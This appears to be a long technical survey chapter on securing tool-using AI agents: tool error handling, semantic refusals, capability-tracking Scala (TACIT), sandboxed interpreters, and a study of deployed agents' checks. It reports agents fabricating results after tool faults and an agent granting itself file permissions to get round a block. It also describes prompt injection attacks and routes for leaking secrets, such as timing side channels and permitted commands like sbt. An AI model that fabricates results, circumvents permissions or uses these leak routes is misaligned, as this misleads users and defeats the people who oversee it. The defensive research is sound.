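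Ma and colleagues scheduled 864 runs with four models. Agents lost protection 97 times in the 288 runs without enforcement and never in the 576 runs with it. They acknowledge that a correctly built check should produce zero losses. The result also covers only the actions that pass through the check. The comparison is still useful because the same models with the same tools often dropped the protection when nothing enforced it. With faults and no enforcement, Qwen Plus lost it in 75% of runs and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 47%.

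Anyone who can make a protective service fail could exploit this without writing any malicious instructions, so filters that search for prompt injection would not detect the attack.

### The same error in a different place

The right response depends on the kind of error. A call that failed because a service was briefly overloaded may work if the model repeats it. If an argument was empty, the model has to supply a value. If the service refused access, the model should stop and tell the user.

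In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether models choose correctly and whether the choice depends on where the error appears in the conversation. They used 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each always picked the most probable token, so repeated runs gave identical results.

The host normally leaves the error inside the tool's result. With the error there, five of the six main models in the first experiment retried the call after a temporary fault at most 37% of the time. When the same error appeared instead in a note from the "tool runtime" in the user's part of the conversation, those five responded correctly to temporary and correctable errors almost every time.

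The first version of the note replaced the failed call, which disappeared from the conversation. With this version, Llama-3.1-8B kept making calls after access had been refused. Adding "Do not call any tool again." to the note didn't stop it in any of 60 cases. Putting the note in a new user message after the failed call did, in 59 of 60. The larger Llama-3.3-70B behaved similarly:

| How Llama-3.3-70B received a permanent error | Stopped correctly |
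|---|---|
| In the tool's result, as usual | 95% |
| In a note, with the failed call removed | 2% |
| In a new user message, with the failed call kept | 100% |

For most other models, the two kinds of note worked about equally well. Without the two Llama models, the average difference was at most 0.2 percentage points. An error message format that works for one model may therefore not be safe for another, so a host should test again after changing models.

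Woo and colleagues also built the last version into the program that runs the model and tested it with a coding agent. In 12 runs, the agent needed data from a service that refused access. With the new message, it reported the problem every time after a single request. With the ordinary error, it reported the problem in 7 of 12 runs and kept sending requests. In 5 of 12, it wrote a file of results that it could only have made up. The difference is large, though the sample is small, with only two models and six tasks.

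On ToolMaze, a benchmark of failing tools, the new messages increased success after visible errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. On another benchmark, they had no measurable effect. The software had to infer the kind of error from its wording, and on ToolMaze it gave correct advice for only 29.8% of visible errors. An alternative version that received the exact kind of each fault scored 17 to 19 points higher, even though it left its advice inside the tool's result. The two versions differed in several ways, so this isn't a clean test, but it suggests that tools should report the kind of failure in a separate field, much as an exception's class identifies it in Java.

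Advising an agent to retry a payment is dangerous, because a refund that timed out may still have gone through. Woo and colleagues would limit this advice to calls that read data, are known to be safe to repeat, or have protection against duplicates from another system. They also warn that their note moves text written by a tool into the user's part of the conversation, where an injected instruction may carry more weight.

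### Failures that look like data

A tool can also fail without producing an error. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server. The study introduced nine kinds of fault and compared the agents' final answers with the correct ones over 2,100 runs. It counted an answer as fabricated if the agent presented a wrong or unsupported result as fact.

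| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly as successful as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often, so a model's success rate doesn't reveal how it fails. The kind of fault made even more difference than the model:

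| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |

In one task, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the true $48,750. To isolate the effect of the returned content, the researchers varied only what the tool returned and kept everything else about the fault the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs with partial data, 19.8% with an empty result and 16.0% with an explicit refusal.

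A shortened table causes the same problem as an error code of −1 returned as an ordinary value. It arrives as a normal result, so no error handler runs, and the model continues with the wrong numbers. When the data was incomplete or garbled, agents repeated the affected call more than once in only 55 of 609 runs.

Instructions to be honest helped only when the agent could tell that something was wrong. Telling agents never to invent data cut fabrication after a denied permission from 15% to 6%, but with partial data the rate went from 38% to 40%. Adding a second model to monitor the agent, and code to compare the agent's answers with the tools' outputs, reduced overall fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. These checks also did little about partial data, because an answer calculated from half a table matches the half that the agent received.

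If `get_order` returned two of an order's three items without warning, an agent might refuse a valid refund on the third. The tool's author is in a better position to prevent this than the agent. A tool that can detect that its result is incomplete should report an error. If it can't detect this, it can return the expected number of rows, and the host can compare that with the number that arrived.

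All three studies are weak evidence about the best current agents. Several of the models they tested, such as GPT-4o mini and the Llama 3.1 family, date from 2024, and many are small. Kaynar and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model than any they tested, only to grade the answers. Stronger models may recover better, and results varied enough between models in each study that it is risky to apply any single percentage to another agent.

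### Refusals that list what is still allowed

A host that simply blocks a call leaves the model to guess what to do instead. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, present a system that gives the model more to work with. A second model checks each proposed call without reading the web pages or emails that the agent has read. It asks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the call serves the user's request, and whether the arguments match what the user specified. If a check fails, the agent receives what Ying and colleagues call a semantic exception, with five fields:

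- the check that failed
- the rule that the call broke
- the reason
- the conditions that a new call must meet
- the part of the user's goal that the agent may still pursue.

For the shop, a refusal in this style might be:

```
type:              integrity
violated_rule:     order does not match the request
rationale:         the customer asked about order 1042, not 1043
constraints:       refund order 1042 only; at most 2400 cents
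allowed_objective: refund the broken lamp
```

The agent then gets one chance to revise the call. Ying and colleagues compared this with a version that only blocks. Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison in their 864-run experiment. One version of ARGUS returned a general message that it had blocked the call, and another returned a message stating what protection was missing and how to obtain it. The agents had the same tools in both versions.

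| Test | Tasks completed, bare refusal | Tasks completed, refusal with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| AgentVisor, attack in the user's own message | 0% | 86% |
| AgentVisor, attack in data the agent reads | 13% | 67% |
| ARGUS, GPT-4o mini, faulty service | 26% | 64% |
| ARGUS, DeepSeek Flash, faulty service | 78% | 100% |

The zero in the first row is partly a result of the test design, because each message mixed a legitimate task with an injected one and the blocking version rejected the whole message. The ARGUS rows count only tasks that the agent completed with the protection in place. They offer a fairer comparison, but the results depend on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed nearly every task with bare refusals, so guidance could add little, and Qwen Plus improved only slightly. For GPT-4o mini, the uncertainty range just reached zero.

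In its last step, AgentVisor runs the revised call without checking it again, so nothing in the design prevents the second call from breaking the same rule as the first. Even so, attacks succeeded only 0.65% of the time on average in its tests with GPT-4o and GLM-4.7 as the agents. ARGUS checks every call, including its own suggested calls, which adds almost no overhead for the shop's host when the checks are ordinary code.

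Guidance can also reveal too much. If the host refuses a refund on order 2077 with the message "it belongs to another customer", it confirms that the order exists. For any order outside the customer's account, it is safer to say that she has no such order and list her own two order numbers. The host should take these details from its own records and never copy text from a delivery note or an outside tool into the message.

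### What the agent can still do after a refusal

An exception stops one call but leaves the agent with the same goal and all its other tools. Kaynar and colleagues included tasks involving a file that the agent had no permission to read, and their setup normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When they lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on these tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9% because it used its command tool to give itself access. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

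In the experiment this counted as a successful recovery, because the researchers had locked the file only to create a fault. If the shop's staff had locked it to protect customers' addresses, the same behaviour would be a security breach. The operating system would have enforced its refusal correctly in either case. A more capable agent was much better at finding the way around it, so badly placed refusals may be less effective against stronger models.

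To judge whether a refusal is effective, the shop therefore has to check whether other tools can produce the same effect as the blocked call. For example, `run_query` can issue refunds if its database account has write access.

The host can also avoid giving the model every decision. Its code catches each exception first, so it can act before the model reads anything. Woo and colleagues list several agent frameworks with such handlers. Google's development kit, for example, has an add-on that retries a failed tool up to three times and adds advice for the model. In October 2026 they found no controlled evaluation of any of these handlers. (Some handlers in deployed agents allow a call when the check on it crashes, a problem that a later section covers.)

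For the refunds assistant, the host could divide the work like this:

| Failure | What the host does | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| `get_order` times out | Repeats the call, which only reads data | The order, or a notice that it is unavailable |
| `issue_refund` times out | Looks up whether the payment went through | "Paid", "not paid" or "staff are checking" |
| Amount above the limit | Rejects the call | The field, the limit and the price of the order |
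| Identity not verified | Rejects the call | The need to call `verify_identity` first |
| Repeated refusals in one conversation | Removes `issue_refund` from the list of tools and alerts staff | A notice that staff will handle the refund |

The agent loses a tool only in the last row. Removing the tool matters most when an injected delivery note prompted the refused calls, because the note stays in the model's input after each refusal and can influence the next call as easily as the first.

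## Type systems that track which resources agent-written code can reach

So far, the model has generated one call at a time, and the host has checked each call before running it. Some agents work differently. The model writes a short program that makes several calls, and the host runs the whole program. For the broken lamp, it might be:

```
val order = getOrder(1042)
if order.status == "delivered" then
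  issueRefund(1042, order.priceCents, Damaged)
```

When a model writes a program that calls tools, it doesn't have to read each result before generating the next call. But a program can also do things that a single tool call can't, such as casting an object to another type or saving a reference for later. The tool that accepts the program typically has one main parameter, a string called `code`, so its schema restricts the model no more than the schema of `run_query` does. Any real limit has to come from whatever checks or runs the program.

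Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, use a compiler to track which resources agent-written code can reach. Their system, TACIT, runs as a Model Context Protocol server, so existing agents can connect to it. The agent writes programs in Scala 3, using a library of typed methods for files, commands and the network. TACIT runs a program only if the whole program compiles. Otherwise, the agent receives the compiler's error messages and can try again.

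### Types that list what a function can use

As in the object-capability languages described earlier, a TACIT program needs a reference to a file before it can use it. In those languages, however, a function written in the middle of a program can use any variable around it, and its type doesn't reveal which ones it uses. Suppose `f` is a file and a program contains this function:

```
(s: String) => f.write(s)
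```

In ordinary Scala, its type is `String => Unit`, where `Unit` means that it returns no useful value. A function that ignores the string and does nothing has the same type.

*Capture checking*, an experimental extension of Scala 3, adds the missing information. The compiler gives the function the type `String ->{f} Unit`. The braces contain the *capture set*, which lists every capability the function might use. The compiler includes `f` even if the function only calls another function that uses `f`.

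| Type | What the function may use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Unit` | No capabilities |
| `String ->{f} Unit` | At most `f` |
| `String => Unit` | Any capability |

A function with an empty capture set is *pure*. It can compute a result from its argument, but it can't write to a file, send a request or print anything. The compiler accepts a function with a smaller capture set where a larger one is allowed, but not the reverse, so it rejects a function that uses `f` where a method requires a pure one.

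Objects have capture sets too. If a logger keeps a file system `fs` in a private field, its type is `Logger^{fs}`, so a program can't hide a capability from the compiler by storing it inside another object. Boruch-Gruszecki and Odersky developed the underlying theory, in which types record the variables a value captures.

With these types, a library can require one computation to be pure while the rest of the program reads files and sends messages. Odersky and colleagues call this *local purity*.

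### Permissions that end with a block

A TACIT program gets access to files by requesting it for a block of code. Here, the program tries to keep the access for longer:

```
val later = requestFileSystem("/shop") { fs =>
  () => fs.access("prices.txt").read()
}
later()
```

The block returns a function that would read the file after the block ends. That function has the type `() ->{fs} String`, but `fs` exists only inside the block and can't appear in any type outside it, so the compiler rejects the program. Storing the function in a container or an outside variable fails for the same reason.

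Scala's *Capture Checking* reference page gives a less obvious example. A program may write to a log file while it squares the numbers in an ordinary list, because it finishes all the work before closing the file. The same code is an error for a lazy list, which computes each element only when it is used, because the program would still need the log file after closing it.

The compiler doesn't check the path `prices.txt`, which is an ordinary string. The library checks at run time that the path is inside `/shop`, and throws an exception if it isn't.

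### Secrets that a program can process but not send

Suppose the shop's manager asks an agent to summarise a file of complaints that contains customers' names and addresses. Another company runs the agent's model, and the shop doesn't want to send it the file. An administrator can mark the folder `private` as classified. Programs then receive the text of its files in a wrapper, `Classified[String]`, whose main method is:

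```
def map[U](op: T -> U): Classified[U]
```

`map` applies a function to the hidden text and wraps the result again. The single arrow means the function must be pure. The compiler accepts this program:

```
requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  val complaints = readClassified("private/complaints.txt")
  val summary = chat(complaints.map(t => "Summarise: " + t))
  writeClassified("private/summary.txt", summary)
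}
```

`chat` sends the text to a separate model that the shop trusts, perhaps on its own computers, and the answer comes back wrapped. The model that wrote the program sees neither the complaints nor the summary. The compiler rejects this version:

```
requestFileSystem("/shop") {
  val complaints = readClassified("private/complaints.txt")
  val out = access("public/notes.txt")
  complaints.map(t => out.write(t))
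}
```

The error message lists `String ->{out} Unit` as the type found and `String -> Unit` as the type required. Odersky and colleagues show the same kind of error from a program in their tests. Printing the text inside `map` fails too, because printing also needs a capability.

If a program prints the wrapper, the agent receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user sees the real text through a separate channel. The wrapper persists between requests, so if the manager then asks how long the summary is, the agent can write a program that counts the characters, and only the manager sees the number.

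This is a version of the Dual LLM pattern in which a compiler enforces the separation. `getOrder` could also return delivery notes as `Classified[String]` to hide them from the model that writes the programs.

### Safe mode and exceptions

A capture set is useless if a program can discard it. With an unchecked cast, a program could pass off a function that writes to a file as a pure one, much as the downcast in the Java example turned a read-only view back into an order. TACIT therefore uses *safe mode*, a restricted version of Scala. According to Scala's *Safe Mode*, it has these restrictions:

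- Programs can't use unchecked casts, reflection, a module of unsafe features, or annotations that switch off the compiler's checks.
- The compiler tracks all capabilities, including those for changing data.
- Programs can use global objects only if those objects are safe themselves.

Someone still has to decide which library code is safe, as with Joe-E. The compiler has a list of approved parts of the standard library, and programmers can add their own code by marking it `@assumeSafe`. The compiler doesn't verify this label. Scala's example is an email module that asks the user to confirm before it sends anything. An agent's program can call this module but not the mailer behind it.

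Safe mode does not restrict exceptions, although they can carry secrets. A function inside `map` could throw an exception with a customer's complaint as its message. The function's capture set would be empty, but the complaint would leave the wrapper if the exception reached the agent.

Scala's designers consider it too cumbersome to require a `CanThrow` capability for every exception, for much the same reason that Java exempts errors such as division by zero from checking. Scala could still require these capabilities, as in the scheme from the previous section, and capture checking closes that scheme's gap for functions that outlive their `try` block.

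TACIT instead catches exceptions at run time by running the agent's code inside `Try`, a standard Scala class that turns an exception into an ordinary failure value. The library can then wrap that value in `Classified` like any other result. As in Joe-E, exceptions can't contain capabilities.

Hiding exceptions also hides mistakes. In one of the experiments below, an exception inside `map` produced an empty answer for the user, and the agent received no error message. The researchers therefore instructed agents to return a sentence such as "No matching transaction" instead of throwing an exception.

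`Try` can also catch exceptions it shouldn't. Scala uses exceptions to implement `break`, which leaves a block early with a result. *Capture checking and lateral escape of Labels*, a post on a forum for Scala's developers, shows an example where `Try` catches the exception from a `break`, so the program returns −1 instead of 42. The post proposes allowing only pure code inside `Try`.

### Tests with secret files

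To test TACIT, Odersky and colleagues built a software project with a folder of secrets, including confidential documents and passwords for online services. They gave agents 12 legitimate tasks, such as listing the features of a web service or summarising a classified report. They combined each task with 10 prompt injections, ranging from notes in code comments to ready-made programs for reading the secret files. In 11 further trials, the user asked for secrets directly or pretended to be someone with a right to them, such as a system administrator.

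That makes 131 trials for each model. The researchers ran all of them twice, once with the secrets in the wrapper and once with them in plain text.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrapped | Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | MiniMax M2.5, wrapped | MiniMax M2.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak, 120 trials with injections | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| No leak, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 27.3% |
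| No leak, all 131 trials | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

The injections are a weak test of the wrapper, because nearly all of them also failed without it. The 11 malicious requests are more informative. With plain text, MiniMax revealed secrets in 8 of them and Claude in 2, but neither revealed any with the wrapper.

Zero leaks is roughly what the design should guarantee, so these results mainly show that the software had no obvious flaws. A harder test would use attacks designed to exploit bugs in the compiler or library.

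The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful here. Claude completed more tasks with it, but this may be due to the setup. Without the wrapper, Claude often ran out of time or turns, and sometimes stopped to warn the user when it noticed an injection.

### The cost of writing Scala

Agents might do worse at ordinary work if they have to write typed programs in a less common language. Odersky and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a customer service simulation, and ran each task ten times. The agents had the same tools in both versions.

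| Tasks solved | Airline, tool calls | Airline, Scala | Shop, tool calls | Shop, Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 43.8% | 45.2% | 53.3% | 57.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.4% | 61.0% | 75.1% | 77.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 74.6% | 75.5% |

Scala did slightly better in every case. Odersky and colleagues attribute this to clearly structured results and helpful error messages. Agents had to rewrite 0.3% to 7.9% of their programs, and those took 1.1 to 1.4 retries on average. Many of the errors were unrelated to security. For example, agents wrote `$50` inside a string, where Scala reads a dollar sign as the start of a variable.

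On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software problems, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools, a difference of five problems. TACIT may be less natural for this work because programmers usually use shell commands for it.

*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a later system from the same research group, had less favourable results. It lets the model fill gaps in a running program with Scala code, including code that controls the agent's own loop. On τ²-bench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76.0% of 392 tasks this way and 90.0% with ordinary tool calls. This 14-percentage-point gap is large, although the paper's abstract describes the results as "on par".

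The compiler rejected 22.4% of this model's programs in the shop tasks. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, it rejected 3.2% in the shop tasks but 89% in the telephone-company tasks. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the models saw less Scala than Python in training. The two systems differ too much for a direct comparison, but how much typed code hinders an agent clearly depends on the model and the task.

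Someone also has to write the typed library. TACIT's reusable part has about 1,000 lines, and each τ²-bench domain needed a few hundred more, about as many as the JSON schemas they replaced. Others have started to build on TACIT's approach. The Scala Days talk *Making the AI agents safe with Scala* presents CapybaraClaw, a permanently running agent that uses it.

### One successful injection in AgentDojo

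Odersky and colleagues also adapted AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark, and ran about 1,900 attacks against agents based on two models. AgentDojo counted one attack as a success. A user had asked the agent to book a particular hotel, and the attacker had added a recommendation for a different hotel to its reviews. The agent booked the correct hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, and AgentDojo counted the attack as successful because it found the other hotel's name there.

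Odersky and colleagues don't consider this a hole in the type system, because their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. They're right, but the attacker still got the user's own assistant to deliver a planted recommendation, which the user might follow next time.

This version of AgentDojo also uses the wrapper to hide injected instructions from the model that writes the programs, by returning emails, web pages and reviews as `Classified` text. This probably explains most of the failed attacks. Pure functions seem to have mattered less, because the researchers warn agents that side effects inside `map` happen immediately, and the method for sending money doesn't require a capability.

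With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the task completion rates of TACIT and CaMeL, the system that labels each value with its origin, were within nine percentage points of each other in three of the four areas. In the fourth, travel, TACIT completed 64.3% of tasks and CaMeL completed 1.4%. With o4-mini, CaMeL completed more tasks than TACIT in all four areas. The gap was largest for office tasks, where CaMeL completed 81.4% and TACIT completed 52.9%.

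In the closest thing to a follow-up test, 8 of 1,898 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues say these successes are consistent with one of LACUNA's limits, which is that an attacker can misuse any permission the task needs.

### What has to be trusted

TACIT runs any program that the compiler wrongly accepts. Researchers have machine-checked proofs that the basic type system is sound, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that safe mode needs a further proof. Scala's documentation calls capture checking "still highly experimental and unstable".

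AI models can also find flaws in software of this kind. *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (2026) describes three soundness bugs that AI testing found in Lean, the language for machine-checked mathematics. An OpenAI agent turned one of them into two ways to prove a false statement. Lean's developers have fixed all three. Scala's compiler probably has similar bugs, because it is much larger than Lean's proof-checking core.

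In an early version of TACIT's documentation (lampepfl's *TACIT*), a separate program rather than the compiler enforces safe mode by searching the agent's code for forbidden patterns. Such a search is easier to get around than a type checker because programmers can often write the same thing in many ways. Glama's *TACIT*, a copy of a newer version of the documentation, describes an option that adds the compiler's safe mode to the search.

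An agent's program names the folders, commands and websites it wants to use, and an administrator's settings limit which of these it can get. By default, the only files a program can reach are those in the folder where the server started. Websites have no default limit, so if the administrator doesn't list the permitted ones, the only limit is the list in the agent's own program.

This matters because newer versions let programs send classified text to a permitted website, for instance to log in with a password. If the library works as documented, a hijacked agent could name an attacker's website and send it the file of complaints. The compiler would accept the program because the library deliberately allows this. The shop should list the permitted websites before it gives TACIT any secrets.

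The documentation recommends switching off an agent's built-in tools for files, commands and the web, because the compiler does not check what the agent does with them.

The model behind `chat` reads classified text. As with any quarantined model, instructions that a customer hid in the complaints can make it write a false summary. The model must also not keep text from one request and use it in a later answer, and the compiler can't check this.

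### Harm that a well-typed program can do

The mistaken refund on the kettle compiles, because `issueRefund(1043, 2400, Damaged)` has the right types and uses a permission the assistant needs. A program can also issue the same refund twice, since a capture set doesn't limit how often or in what order a program uses a capability. *ETAS* (2026), a language for agent systems, addresses part of this with compiler-checked rules about the order of operations.

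The wrapper keeps text secret but doesn't stop a program from overwriting classified files. The program can wrap any text of its own as `Classified` and write it to one. According to Glama's copy of the documentation, an agent could overwrite the file that lists who may log in to a computer. An administrator can prevent this by making classified files read-only.

A program can also leak information through its running time. A function inside `map` could run for one second if the first bit of a password is 1 and finish immediately if it is 0. Anyone who times the program learns that bit. A random password of 40 characters, each drawn from 64 symbols, contains 40 × 6 = 240 bits, so 240 such programs would reveal all of it. Odersky and colleagues exclude timing from their guarantees.

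The guarantees are also weaker when an agent's program starts another program. The compiler cannot check what the second program does, so the protection depends on the list of permitted commands. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and give `git diff` and `sbt`, the usual build tool for Scala, as examples. But `sbt` runs code from a project's build files, so an agent that can edit those files can make `sbt` run any code. The sample settings in the newer documentation also permit `java` and `make`, which have the same problem. Where security is critical, Odersky and colleagues advise running TACIT inside a sandbox as well.

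### Interpreters with no exits except the host's functions

A host can restrict an agent's programs without special types by running them in an isolated interpreter that has no access to files or the network, and giving them a few functions to call. For the refunds assistant, these would be `getOrder`, `issueRefund` and `sendMessage`.

A program compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format, can affect the outside world only through functions that the host provides, called *imports*. A WebAssembly *component* also declares the types of its imports, so a reviewer can read the list much like a set of tool signatures. Hosts can use a standard set of imports, called WASI, for things like files and clocks. WASI version 0.3.0 dates from June 2026, according to *Don't Trust the Code, Check Its Effects* (2026).

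Cloudflare's Code Mode applies the same idea to agents. It turns an agent's tool declarations into an interface in TypeScript, a typed form of JavaScript. The model writes code that uses this interface, and the code runs in an isolated environment that can reach the internet only through the tools.

Casts and reflection are much less dangerous in such an interpreter because the host's own objects are outside it. The host can also check the arguments of every call, as it would for ordinary tool calls, but it can't track data between calls. Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads a private file with one permitted function and sends the text to a cloud model with another. The leak happens inside the interpreter, where text from the first call becomes an argument of the second.

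A host could prevent this leak at run time by keeping the file's text in an opaque variable outside the interpreter. To process the text, the program would submit a function as source code. The host would run that function in a second interpreter with no imports and store the result under a new name. Like a pure function in Scala, the function couldn't send the text anywhere. However, the host would have to start a new interpreter and copy the data for every step, and the function couldn't use any variables from the original program.

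| Guarantee | Tracked types | Isolated interpreter alone |
|---|---|---|
| A program uses only what the host supplied | Yes, if the compiler and library are correct | Yes, if the interpreter is correct |
| Access ends with the block | The compiler rejects programs that keep it | The host can disable the function, so later calls fail |
| A program can process a secret but not send it | Yes, apart from timing | Only with a second interpreter that has no imports |
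| A program with a type error changes nothing | Yes | No, unless the host checks types first |
| The host can stop an endless loop | Not reliably | Yes |

The fourth guarantee is especially important for payments. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a program that subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns the wrong type of value. In Python, the balance would change before the error appeared, but their compiler rejects the whole program, so the balance stays at 100. In the shop, a program could refund the lamp on its first line and misspell a method on its second. Without a check beforehand, the refund goes through, the program fails, and the agent may write a corrected program that requests the refund again. Ordinary types are enough to prevent this, so a host that runs TypeScript could also do it by checking the types first. Neither approach helps if the program compiles but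 the payment service fails halfway through.

The isolated interpreter handles endless loops better than TACIT does. TACIT can stop waiting for a program after a time limit, but a loop that only computes may keep running in the background.

Odersky and colleagues regard sandboxes and tracked types as complementary, because a sandbox can contain a program that exploits a bug in the language's runtime, while tracked types prevent leaks between permitted functions. An isolated interpreter is probably enough for the refunds assistant, because the assistant has only three narrow tools and its model is meant to read the orders anyway. Tracked types are more useful for the manager's agent, whose program has to process confidential complaints and can also write public files.

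## What deployed agents check around their model calls

Many of the defences described so far exist only as research prototypes. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what popular agents do in practice. It covers the source code of 40 open-source systems, 13.4 million lines in total, including the coding agents Codex and Gemini CLI, the browser agent Skyvern, and assistants for research and finance. The researchers found 496 *call sites*, which are places where a program sends a request to a model and then acts on the reply.

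Some call sites use a model for tasks other than choosing a tool. The shop's program might also ask a model whether a customer's message is abusive, or have it summarise a long conversation. In each case, the rest of the program relies on the reply having properties that the model doesn't guarantee.

### Where the replies go

One reply can contain several results with different uses, so Weng and colleagues split the replies into 917 outputs and traced each one through the code. Of these outputs, 437 (48%) reach control flow, where they affect which operation runs next, or execution, where the program runs them as code. Of those 437, 40% are free text rather than, for example, a choice from a set of options, and 73% go only to the program or to other models, so no user sees them before they take effect.

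Free text can trigger actions nobody intended. Codewhale, a coding agent, runs part of a reply as Python without asking for approval whenever the reply contains a particular marker. In one test, the model refused a malicious request, but its refusal mentioned the marker, so Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation as code.

### Three strengths of enforcement

Weng and colleagues describe what each call site needs as a contract, with conditions on when the program may call the model, what the request must contain, and which replies the program may accept. They also grade how strongly the program enforces each condition. For the shop's rule that customers can get refunds only on their own orders, the grades would look like this:

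| Strength | How the shop could enforce the rule | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Requested in the prompt | The instructions tell the model to refund only this customer's orders | A model error or an injected instruction |
| Checked in code | The host looks up the order's owner and rejects other people's orders | A bug in the check |
| Impossible to violate, because the capability is absent | The refund tool accepts only item 1 or item 2 from the customer's own list | Nothing in the model's reply |

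Withholding a capability from an agent is certain to prevent an effect only if no other tool, such as `run_query`, can produce the same effect, but Weng and colleagues treat an absent capability as protection that can't fail.

*Policy engine*, part of Gemini CLI's documentation, describes both of the stronger kinds of rule. If an administrator denies a tool outright, Gemini CLI blocks it and leaves it out of the tool list it sends the model. If the administrator denies only certain arguments, such as shell commands that begin with `rm -rf`, the tool stays on the list and Gemini CLI checks each call against a pattern.

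Weng and colleagues found 5,017 conditions in the code of the 40 agents. Of these, 70.5% are checked in code, 7.6% rely on the absence of a capability, and the remaining 21.9% are only requests to the model. Among conditions on what is sent to the model, including the instructions in the prompt, 67% are only requests. Code can't check some of these, such as whether the model has reasoned carefully. But 268 of the requests, in 27 agents, concern things that code can always check, such as the length of a list. For example, TradingAgents, a finance agent, asks the model for at most eight market indicators with exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

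Developers don't seem to reserve the stronger methods for the riskier calls. At call sites whose output can reach control flow or execution, 6.7% of conditions rely on an absent capability, compared with 9.8% at other call sites.

### Looking for checks that don't exist

These figures cover only the checks that developers wrote. A missing check leaves no trace in the code, so Weng and colleagues needed a separate account of what each call site should check. They used four AI agents with different information:

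1. The first read the code around a call site and described what the call has to achieve, leaving out how the program does it.
2. The second received only this description and listed the conditions that the call needs. Each condition had to prevent a specific failure without rejecting any legitimate reply.
3. The third received only the source code and listed the conditions that it enforces.
4. The fourth compared the two lists.

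The separation matters because somebody who reads the code first is likely to overlook whatever its programmers overlooked. Ordinary code analysers also overlook flaws. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 217 known flaws in OpenClaw, a personal assistant that is also among the 40 agents. With its standard rules, the analyser found 21.7% of them. Rules written for agents raised this to 66.8%, but on current code they produced many warnings that people had to sort through by hand.

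The second agent's lists contained 2,699 conditions, and the programs failed to meet 63% of them in full:

| Result | Share of expected conditions |
|---|---|
| Fully met | 37% |
| Enforced only for some values, situations or paths through the code | 39% |
| Missing | 15% |
| Contradicted, because the code permits what the condition forbids | 5% |
| Enforced too late or too weakly | 4% |

The share of unmet conditions ranged from 33% to 85% across agents. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, also found that safety controls varied widely, from essentially none to several layers.

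### Checking a reply's form but not its content

At 82% of call sites, the program has code checks both before and after the model call. But only 5.3% satisfy their whole contract, and the median call site satisfies a third of its contract.

Weng and colleagues attribute this contrast to a difference between form and content. Checking form means testing whether the reply is valid JSON with the right fields, while checking content means testing whether the reply is admissible, for instance whether the chosen tool was among those on offer. Most checks after a call deal with form or error recovery. They counted 557 conditions that extract or tidy up the usable part of a reply and 479 that handle errors or retry, but only 114 that compare a value with a permitted list or range. Conditions on replies are almost all in code (97%), yet they have the highest share of unmet expectations, at 72%.

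A host may run code before and after the model call without checking whether the requested action is allowed. If it only parses a refund call, validates its types and retries after a timeout, it would still refund order 2077, even though that order belongs to another customer.

The 5.3% figure is low largely because one partly met condition is enough to fail a call site. Programs fully meet 37% of conditions, so if a call site needed four and the program met each independently at that rate, it would meet all four only 0.37⁴ ≈ 1.9% of the time. The median of one third gives a better idea of a typical call site.

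Protection is weakest where the expected contract requires that the model lack a capability altogether, which is the area closest to object capabilities. Only 25% of these conditions withhold the capability from the model. Developers used a check in code instead in 40% of cases and a sentence in the prompt in 8%, which leaves about 27% with no matching protection. OpenManus, a general-purpose agent, gives its planner a tool that can also delete plans.

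### Tool names that nobody offered

A host should run a call only if the tool's name is on the list it gave the model, as the section on dispatch explains. Goose, another general-purpose agent, accepts names it never offered the model. Weng and colleagues found 138 places, across 28 of the 40 agents, where a program carries out an action without properly checking that it is in the permitted set.

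*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) separates two mistakes that can look alike. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, the lookup fails and nothing happens. If it calls a real tool that the host withheld at this step, a lookup in the full list of tools succeeds, and valid arguments also pass the schema check. In the shop, `issue_refund` could then run before the customer has confirmed her email address.

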